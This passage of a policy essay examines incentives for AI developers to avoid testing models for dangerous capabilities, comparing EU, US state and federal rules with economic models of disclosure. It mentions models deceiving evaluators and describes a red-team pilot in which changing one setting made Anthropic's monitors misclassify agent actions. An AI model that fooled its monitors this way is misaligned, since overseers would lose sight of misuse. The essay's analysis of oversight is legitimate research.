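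Article 55 is short, and developers could dispute what counts as the state of the art. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to supply the detail. Signing it is optional, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign that summer, but Article 55 still applies to it.

The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template that developers can adapt for the Code, lists them as cyberattacks, weapons that cause mass casualties, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't leave cyberattacks out of its framework to avoid learning how much risk its model poses.

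An appendix to the Code guards against weak tests by requiring evaluations to be repeatable, free of errors in method, and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. Signatories must also use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods must reduce the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them, and they must match what people who might misuse the model could do. A developer might have to give the model better tools, more computing time or further training.

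In the earlier example, a model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts at a dangerous task. Under the Code, a developer would struggle to defend stopping after 10 failed attempts if a criminal could easily make 1,000. But the Code doesn't set a minimum number of attempts, so a developer can still argue that 50 are enough.

Signatories must also let qualified outside evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access they should get, including access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model could do. A developer may skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that a comparable model is safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

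Both exceptions leave room for judgement, as does a more general one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets a signatory use a less advanced method if that method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The developer makes these judgements first, and the AI Office may challenge them later.

The developer in the example can't use these exceptions easily. Its programmers think the new model is better at finding security flaws than the last one, so it can hardly claim the two are equally safe. If it signed the Code, it must run a serious cyberattack evaluation before release. Otherwise, it must show by some other means that it met the standard of Article 55, which would be hard without testing the danger its staff had raised.

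If the evaluation shows that the model can help a criminal break into a network, the Act doesn't automatically forbid its release. The developer must document the result and reduce the risk. As a signatory, it must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a report on the model. It has to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Customers may therefore never see the result, so the developer has less reason to fear lost sales than the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model do, though it still has to pay for the safeguards.

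Testing before release may come too late if the developer already uses the model internally. The EU's AI Act applies once a developer places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes building the model into the developer's own AI system and selling that system or putting it into service. Developers are exempt if they use the system only for internal work that doesn't affect anyone's rights, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff used such a model in a Paris office would probably have to comply, while one that used it only in San Francisco might not.

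### How the Commission can enforce the Act

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models itself and order a developer to restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The developer in the example would gain little by saying it never learned what its model could do, because failing to find out would be the offence. The programmers' messages would help show that the failure was deliberate.

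The power to examine models also matters because a regulator can use it to obtain results that the developer never did. A developer that expects this gains less from staying ignorant. The size of this effect depends on how often the Commission examines models, and it has to choose among many.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or recall under these powers. It has had them only since August, and models on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

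### Why California chose disclosure

California's legislature first tried to require testing. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four main duties. Developers must publish a framework, post a report when they release a new model, send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report serious incidents to that office.

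California legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A State Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to allow time for an auditing industry to develop, but the final law omits it. Late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also required developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internally used models, instead of making those assessments public.

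New York's law changed in a similar way. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the whole text with one close to California's. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

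### Whether a developer can promise very little

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording for the main duty, which applies to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover subjects including how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outsiders to assess risks, and manages risks from its internal use of models. Smaller developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

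A developer whose framework left out one of these subjects would break the law, but the law doesn't set a standard for how good the developer's methods must be. Suppose the framework in the example says that staff compare each new model with the previous one and that a senior official then decides whether the new model could cause a catastrophe. That describes a way of assessing thresholds, and the developer can follow it without ever having the model attack a practice network.

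New York's wording is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while in California and Illinois the framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. New York's attorney general could argue that two vague sentences about staff judgement aren't enough detail. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has ruled on this yet.

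The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates industry best practices. If most large developers run cyberattack evaluations, one that doesn't may have trouble explaining why. But the developer only has to describe its approach, so it could write that it considered the practice and found its own method better.

A developer that promises tests, however, must run them. If the framework in the example lists a cyberattack evaluation before every release, skipping one is a violation, with a fine of up to $1 million in each state. A framework that promises more tests therefore creates more legal risk. A developer's lawyers may advise it to promise only what it is certain to do, even if its safety staff plan to do more.

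All three states also let the developer revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On this wording, it could remove the cyberattack evaluation on 1 March, release the model on 10 March, and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March. It would have to avoid claiming on 10 March that it was following the old version.

Customers can learn from the frameworks which dangers a developer doesn't test for. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, however, customers already know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and some firms still profit more by not testing. Publishing a framework helps more if it leads customers to expect every developer to test, as in the version of Bar-Gill and Porat's example where buyers assume the worst about any house without a survey.

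### Which results the states make public

When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. New York's text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply this duty to assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, so it may not cover tests that staff run on their own initiative. On this reading, the developer in the example could investigate its suspicion privately, learn that the model can attack networks, and leave the result out of its report.

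This makes ignorance less useful to the developer than to the homeowner with the damp foundations, who must hand over any survey she has. The developer can sometimes learn the truth without disclosing it. But having the result is still dangerous, because a victim's lawyers could obtain it in a lawsuit and because all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

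These laws limit strategic ignorance mainly by banning misleading statements. The ban doesn't cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer with no reason for concern could honestly publish that it knows of no catastrophic risk. If the developer in the example published the same sentence, a prosecutor who found the programmers' messages could argue that it was neither honest nor reasonable. That developer would be safer publishing nothing about cyberattacks beyond what the framework requires.

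For internal use, the duty covers more assessments but still doesn't require any. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York and Illinois have the same rule, normally with a summary every three months. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, unless its framework promised one.

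The incident rules also depend on what a developer knows. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it decides that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Most reportable incidents involve actual death, injury or very large losses. A bad result in a cyberattack evaluation isn't an incident, so the developer in the example wouldn't have to report it under this rule.

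### Attacks that a person directs

The state laws may not cover the programmers' suspicion. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, expert-level help from the model is enough. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". California's definition has the same condition for cyberattacks.

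A criminal who asks the model for help, reads its answers and directs the break-in is supervising it. Even if the attack cost $2 billion, it would seem to fall outside the definition. These laws would then not require the developer to assess that danger, give the state a summary of it or take care in what it says about it. If the criminal instead told the model to attack a list of companies and left it to work alone, the definition might apply.

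A cyberattack evaluation usually measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses, which is useful information both about attacks that a person directs and about attacks that the model carries out alone. The developer can't know before the test which kind the result will concern. But its lawyers can read the definition and advise that the framework should cover only attacks that the model carries out without supervision.

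A developer may take on more legal risk if its framework covers more than the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The states can fine a developer for failing to comply with its own framework, and OpenAI and others include help with cyberattacks in theirs. If such a developer skipped a promised test, it could argue that the broken promise had nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the law defines it. It might lose that argument, which a developer that never promised the test wouldn't have to make.

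The word "foreseeable" in the definition gives one more small advantage to developers that have never looked for a danger, because they can say they didn't foresee it. This wouldn't help the developer in the example, whose programmers foresaw the danger and wrote it down.

### What an audit in Illinois would check

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first becomes large enough for the requirement to apply. These details come from the engrossed bill, the version that the state Senate passed before the governor signed the act.

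The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the framework includes enough tests. If the developer in the example promised a cyberattack evaluation and skipped it, the auditor should find and report this. If the developer promised only a comparison with the previous model, the auditor could report full compliance.

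The audit might still make ignorance harder to maintain, because the auditor also checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements. An auditor comparing the developer's public statements with its internal records could come across the programmers' messages. The developer can avoid this by saying little in public, or its staff can avoid writing such messages, as Meta's researchers learned to do.

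Illinois also protects employees who report dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting them. Directors and officers must normally receive these reports at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody told them. An employee in the example might use this route, but it covers only staff responsible for assessing serious risks, and only reports of breaches of the act or of dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about attacks directed by criminals couldn't be sure of protection. New York has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

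Two New York State Senate bills would tighten the state's law, but neither has been enacted. *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Regulators could then demand particular tests, and a developer could no longer comply with a framework that promises little. The second bill would have outsiders verify that developers follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced both bills, as well as the amended RAISE Act.

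### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

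The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will use internal controls to monitor what their models can do "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team will make sure that the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess them. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

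Unlike the state laws, the accord commits a company to look for dangers, including cybersecurity dangers, but not to tell the public or the government what it finds. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm has more reason to test if it can keep the results private. If the developer in the example had signed the accord, it would have promised to investigate its programmers' suspicion, but it wouldn't have had to share the result beyond its directors.

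However, nobody can enforce the promise. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company decides what monitoring cybersecurity means, and because the results stay private, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did any. The external evaluator assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might face legal action for deceiving customers, but only if someone found out.

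The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which courts might use in negligence cases.

### Federal orders and proposals

An earlier federal measure could give the government its own test results. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which is mainly about cybersecurity. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that under the order the government asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a later national security memorandum as a turn away from the government's earlier hands-off approach.

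Developers can decline this voluntary arrangement. If the developer in the example agreed, government testers might answer the question its own staff had left open, and it would learn about the danger whether it wanted to or not. It would also have to trust officials with the result, months after the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a model.

It isn't clear what the government would do with the model or tell the developer. On 9 September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for these reviews. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a developer must run its own tests before handing the model over.

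On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The order does not require testing. The White House (2026) proposal for legislation would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary. If Congress adopted it, developers could lose even the duty to follow their own frameworks. *The Great American AI Act*, posted on Rep. Trahan's website, is still a discussion draft.

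### What skipping the test could cost

The size of the fines also affects the decision to test. Suppose the developer in the example thinks a cyberattack evaluation has a 50% chance of finding a danger, and that dealing with the danger would delay the release at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost of testing is then $5 million, plus the price of the test. These figures are invented and leave out lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation.

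If the developer's framework promised the test, a first violation would cost it at most $1 million in each of the three states, or $3 million in total, so it would do better to skip the test even if it were certain to get caught. With an earlier violation in each state, it could owe up to $7 million, because New York and Illinois raise the limit to $3 million for repeat violations. Even then, skipping would leave it better off unless its chance of being caught and fined the full amount was above about 70 percent. If its framework never promised the test, it would owe nothing for skipping it.

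In the EU, the largest fine for a company with $2 billion in revenue is $60 million, or 3 percent of revenue. Skipping the test stops being worthwhile once the chance of that fine exceeds about 8 percent. But the Commission can impose less than the maximum. If it typically fined developers $6 million, skipping the test would remain worthwhile until the chance of a fine exceeded about 83 percent.

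## Does requiring tests solve the problem, and what else could?

A duty to test covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. An American bicycle maker may suspect that its brakes would fail a 250-pound rider, but it has met its duty once it has run the compulsory test with a 150-pound rider. If it must publish whatever else it learns, it has a reason not to test further. A regulator can order a specific test and check that a firm ran it, but it can't make engineers follow up an odd result that the test wasn't designed to catch.

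A looser duty, such as the EU's rule that developers must evaluate their models to the state of the art, can cover dangers that no legislator listed. But AI developers do much of the research that sets the state of the art. If one of them invents a tougher test, regulators may come to expect it from every developer, including the inventor. That gives each developer a reason not to study unfamiliar dangers. Companies bound to a common standard might therefore hold back research without the kind of agreement the cigarette companies needed.

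### When compulsory tests are worth their cost

Even a well-chosen test may cost more than it is worth. Golding's (1982) US Federal Trade Commission working paper, *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, gives an example in which the price of the test determines whether requiring it helps or harms. The figures below are his, converted into dollars.

Each firm makes one item. With the ordinary production process, the item is worth between $0 and $6,400 more than the worst on the market, or $3,200 more on average. A better process costs $100 more and removes the bottom half of that range, which raises the average to $4,800. Customers can't see which process a firm used. A test costs $1,300 and is inconclusive one time in four, and firms may hide bad results.

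| What a single firm does | Gain to the firm | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, but keeps the ordinary process | −$500 | −$1,300 |
| Uses the better process without testing | −$100 | $1,500 |
| Uses the better process and tests | −$200 | $200 |

Without a law, firms do none of these things. A firm that improved its product without testing would get the same price as before and lose the $100. If it also tested, it could prove the improvement three times in four. This would raise its expected price by $1,200 but cost $1,400.

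If the law makes every firm spend $1,300 on a test, the better process costs only $100 more and raises a firm's expected price by $1,200, so all the firms adopt it. Society gains $1,600 in quality for $1,400, a net benefit of $200 per item. If the test cost $1,600 instead, the same law would leave society $100 per item worse off.

The benefit in Golding's example comes from better products, so it would disappear if firms couldn't improve them. When quality is fixed and customers don't mind risk, he finds that tests have no social value and that firms often run too many. Shavell later found much the same. Most of the benefit of a compulsory cyberattack evaluation might likewise come before anyone runs it, because the requirement gives an AI developer a reason to build safeguards early.

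### Testing on a few users first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask how a regulator should treat an AI model when nobody yet knows how much it will harm outsiders. In their analysis, a developer can first release the model to a limited number of users, which they call beta testing, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. They give Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example.

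Suppose, for illustration, that each user would pay $100 for the model, and that society expects each user to cause $150 of harm, spread across everyone else. Releasing it to everyone now would be a mistake, but a small trial might show that the harm is lower. The developer bears almost none of the harm, so it releases the model to everyone. If it had to pay for the harm and also expected $150 per user, it would run the trial first. Even if it had to pay, a developer that expected only $60 of harm per user would release the model to everyone immediately.

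The three economists assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Liability then fails to stop some premature releases, even if courts make developers pay for all the harm. A regulator could charge optimists more, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists. In the model, the best policy by society's estimate of the risk is to cap the number of users during a trial, then use the results to approve or forbid a wider release. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the policy works even if the developer couldn't pay for a disaster. If the optimists turn out to be right, though, the policy delays a useful product.

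In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached a weaker result because the developer also chose how far to go beyond existing models. Trials and approvals alone could then leave society with models that were too risky. The regulator could threaten to reject any model more advanced than it wanted, but developers would know that once they had built one that looked useful, the regulator would do better to approve it.

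Neither version covers strategic ignorance. In the 2026 model, everyone sees what the trial finds, and the chance of a finding depends only on how many people take part. A developer can't choose what to measure, put in little effort or withhold the result. The paper is therefore a good argument for tying release to a trial, but it doesn't show how to get a reluctant developer to run the trial well.

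### What two chemicals laws produced

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that learns that an industrial chemical poses a substantial risk must tell the EPA. The Act did not generally require companies to test chemicals before selling them. The EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people had a lot of contact with it, which was hard to do without test data.

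In 1998 the EPA looked for basic toxicity data on roughly 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full public set for 7 percent and no public data for 43 percent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Only about 15 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals included health or safety test data.

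At least some of the missing data existed, but companies had withheld it. In the early 1990s the EPA capped fines for companies that handed over studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000 studies. Nobody knows how many other studies companies chose not to run.

The EU changed its approach in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, whose slogan is "no data, no market". Companies may not make or import more than a tonne of a substance a year unless they register it and submit safety data, and larger quantities require more data. By 2018, the last deadline for chemicals already on sale, companies had registered about 21,500 substances.

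That is far more than the American law produced, but the figures measure different things. Many registrations rely on old studies or on comparisons with similar chemicals, partly because REACH allows new animal tests only as a last resort. The EU's chemicals agency found important safety information missing from most of the registrations it selected for review. Banning sales without data will produce data, but regulators still have to check its quality. Congress moved closer to the European approach in 2016, when it made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required the agency to assess new chemicals before companies sell them.

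### Treating an untested product as dangerous

REACH is close to an adverse presumption, under which an untested product counts as dangerous until tests show otherwise. Under an ordinary testing duty, a regulator has to notice that a test is missing and then punish the firm, whereas under a presumption the firm loses out automatically if it doesn't test.

A new calculation, not from Polinsky and Shavell, applies a presumption to the worked example, in which half the products are harmless and half cause $6 of harm. It also includes a fixed loss of $6,000 for a firm that reports harm. With that loss, a test is worth −$750 under mandatory disclosure alone, so no firm tests.

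Now suppose that regulators and customers treat every untested product as if it caused $6 of harm. In thousands of dollars:

profit without a test = 4 − 6 = −2

average profit with a test = (25 + 4 − 6) / 2 = 11.5

value of a test = 11.5 − (−2) = 13.5

A test is now worth $13,500, and about 68 percent of firms run one. If only the regulator applies the presumption and customers still expect average harm from an untested product, a test is worth $5,250 and about 26 percent of firms run one.

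Under the full presumption, many of these firms spend too much on testing. A published result is worth $3,375 to a firm and its customers, and only 169 firms in 1,000 can test for less than that. The most expensive tests are worth running only if they also provide roughly $10,100 of benefit to outsiders, such as people a dangerous product might injure. A benefit that large is plausible for an AI model that could help someone make a weapon, but not for most products.

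Some firms would withdraw their products instead of testing them. If withdrawing were free, a test would be worth $12,500, and 375 of every 1,000 firms would withdraw without testing. About half of their products would have been harmless.

A presumption also makes a sham test more tempting. A test designed to always give a clean result would be worth $12,750 to a firm under mandatory disclosure alone, if customers believed it, and $27,000 under the full presumption. A presumption therefore needs strict rules about what counts as a test, and for many AI dangers nobody has agreed on such rules yet.

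### Making bad news cost less

Legislators could instead reduce what a firm loses when it finds a danger. One way is to delay disclosure until after the sale. The homeowner who suspects water under her house would then hand over her survey once the price was fixed, and the new owner could still make repairs. Finding water would no longer cost her anything, but she would have no reason to pay for the survey, since the price couldn't rise. If the survey did find water, the buyer would have paid too much. Delayed disclosure would hardly work for chatbots, because subscribers renew every month, and it does nothing for victims of a cyberattack, who never signed a contract.

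Another option is to require firms to report results only to a regulator. Bad results then wouldn't reduce their sales, although the regulator might still impose conditions. For some AI dangers, secrecy also protects the public. If a model finds a new way to break into hospital computers, the government can warn hospitals before criminals learn of it. But customers would keep buying products that the maker knows are harmful, and outsiders couldn't check whether the regulator acted. If the government has already suspended a competitor's model, a developer may also fear the government more than its customers.

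A third approach is to reduce penalties for faults that a firm finds itself. Under an audit policy dating from 1995, the EPA waives most of the fine when a company discovers its own breach of environmental law through regular checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly. The EPA can still claim any money the company saved by breaking the law. Companies get no reduction for breaches they discover through monitoring that the law already requires, so the policy gives them a reason to look further, which a testing duty does not.

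AI developers would gain less from such a policy, because a model's dangerous ability usually isn't a breach of any law, so there is no fine to waive. They risk delays, lost customers and lawsuits, and a regulator can't do much about the last two. Legislators could stop victims from using a developer's own safety tests as evidence, but some victims would then be unable to prove their case.

The table applies these ideas to the worked example, again with a loss of $6,000. These are also new calculations.

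| Rule | Value of a test to the firm, before its cost | Firms that test, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms must publish results | −$750 | 0 |
| Firms must publish, and the government halves the loss for faults they find themselves | $750 | 37 |
| Firms must publish, and the government removes that loss | $2,250 | 112 |
| Firms report only to a regulator and may publish good results | $3,940 | 197 |
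| Firms must publish, and the regulator presumes that untested products are harmful | $5,250 | 262 |
| Firms must publish, and both the regulator and customers presume so | $13,500 | 675 |

Removing the loss gets fewer firms to test than either presumption does. It is also a bad idea if the loss is the cost of safeguards, because then the firm learns about the danger and does nothing. Paying for the tests wouldn't be enough in the top row, where the government would have to cover the whole cost of each test and add at least $750.

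### Registering tests before they are run

A firm that must announce a test before starting it can't later hide that it took place. Drug regulators and medical journals adopted trial registers for this reason. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) cites a study of antidepressant trials which found that only 3 of the 36 with negative or doubtful results were published as such, compared with nearly all the positive ones.

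Their model concerns a drug already on sale, whose maker can run another trial to show that the drug is as good as a rival's. They find that voluntary registers achieve nothing, because a company that registers a trial and then doesn't report the result looks as if it is hiding a failure. The company does better not to register.

A compulsory register makes drug trials visible but reduces companies' incentive to run them. Without a register, doctors who expect a trial suspect that a company that publishes nothing is hiding bad results. A register lets a company prove that it ran no trial, so it can stay ignorant without giving doctors a reason to think worse of its drug.

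Suppose doctors think there is a 50 percent chance that the drug is as good as its rival, and a trial has an 80 percent chance of settling the question. The drug's profit rises with the square of doctors' confidence, from nothing if they learn that it is worse to $25 million if they stay at 50 percent and $100 million if they are certain that it is as good. To show the size of the effect, the table applies the formulas and reasoning in the 2009 paper to these invented figures.

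| Rule | Most the company would pay for a trial |
|---|---|
| No rules, and doctors expect a trial | $38.9 million |
| Compulsory register of trials | $16.7 million |
| Compulsory register, with a database where companies may post results | $20 million |
| Results database without a register, and doctors treat silence as a bad result | $45 million |

The database works best without a compulsory register because an honest company can use it to show that its trial was inconclusive. Doctors can then assume that a silent company had a bad result, and a company that runs no trial earns no profit. This works only if doctors know when to expect a trial. If they don't, Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to using both. But if profits rose in proportion to doctors' confidence, a compulsory register would make even a free trial worthless to the company, with or without the database.

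A register of dangerous-capability evaluations could help with weak tests as well as hidden ones. If a developer had to register 100 attempts at a task, it couldn't stop after 10 failures and report that the model never succeeded. But developers could evade this register more easily than drug companies can evade a register of trials. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because it needs hospitals and patients, while an AI developer's staff can try a dangerous task in an afternoon and then register only the tests they expect the model to pass.

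### Tests by rivals and governments

A firm gains little from ignorance if someone else will find the danger anyway. Competitors have a strong reason to look, because they profit when a rival's product leaves the market. In 2002, reportedly after a tip from a competitor, Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, a toxic metal. Sony lost $110 million in revenue, according to Plambeck and Taylor's *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (2015).

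Competitors can often test more cheaply than regulators because they already have the equipment and know which parts are likely to be faulty. Checking one personal computer for six banned substances could mean testing about 3,000 materials and cost a regulator as much as $200,000, whereas a competitor can tell the regulator which parts to test.

Plambeck and Taylor find that a regulator's testing can displace testing by competitors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose competitors alone would catch a faulty product 60 percent of the time. If the regulator then tests enough to catch it 20 percent of the time on its own, competitors cut back until the overall chance is 60 percent again, so the public money spent on testing does not improve detection. If the regulator tests heavily, competitors stop testing altogether, and firms may take less care over their products than before.

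Testing by rivals works best in their model when a moderate number of firms have strong brands and the standard protects customers. The leading AI developers meet the first condition, but the second doesn't clearly hold, because many of the worst dangers fall on people who aren't customers. Competitors also can't test a model until it is on sale, and they may not want to draw attention to a danger that their own models share.

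A government institute could test products whether or not a firm's rivals had a reason to. In the worked example with a $6,000 loss, a firm is $750 better off if it doesn't test. If the institute tested half of all untested products and published the results, that advantage would fall to $375. If it tested all of them, the advantage would disappear, but firms still wouldn't gain by paying for tests themselves. The public would then depend on the institute's skill and on its access to products, which American developers can refuse to give.

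### Evaluators inside the company

Independent evaluators who work inside a company can follow up on anything that looks odd, which a list of compulsory tests can't do. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this an embedded assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The evaluators' access to internal systems, staff and documents is similar to that of the company's own risk assessors.

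In a March 2026 pilot, a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems and found a flaw that a regulator writing a list of tests would be unlikely to think of. Changing a single setting made the monitors misclassify what the company's AI agents were doing, so anyone misusing the agents was much less likely to be caught. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

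Embedded evaluators can also examine a model before it is finished. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluations itself.

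Access has been uneven. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating that attack. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic was the first to act on the promises that it and OpenAI made in September 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

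METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is allowed to tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to the same report.

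Anthropic can remove customer data, some details of how its models work, and information covered by legal privilege, which Meta claimed for its lawyers' advice on research. If a lawyer at Anthropic advised staff not to run a test, METR might be unable to publish that advice, but it could still report that nobody had run the test.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry closely, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

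The developer still takes a legal risk by letting evaluators in. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise demand an AI evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary embedded assessments may expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational damage while shielding those that refuse to take part. Developers may therefore have the same reason to avoid evaluators that the homeowner has to avoid a surveyor.

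They suggest several ways to reassure developers, including letting a company check the findings for factual errors and publish a reply. They also mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause would let developers hide bad results again. More developers might then agree to take part, just as more firms test when disclosure is voluntary, but the public would mostly hear from those with good results. Their own recommendation is stricter. Evaluators would work continuously, report in detail at least every quarter and control what they publish, while the developer could redact only sensitive information.

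Bank examiners and government slaughterhouse inspectors don't need a company's invitation. But American slaughterhouses already had inspectors on site when, according to meat-grinding companies, some slaughterhouses refused to sell to customers who tested for E. coli. An evaluator inside an AI company could be just as ineffective without the right and the computing power to run new tests, and without staff willing to say what worries them.
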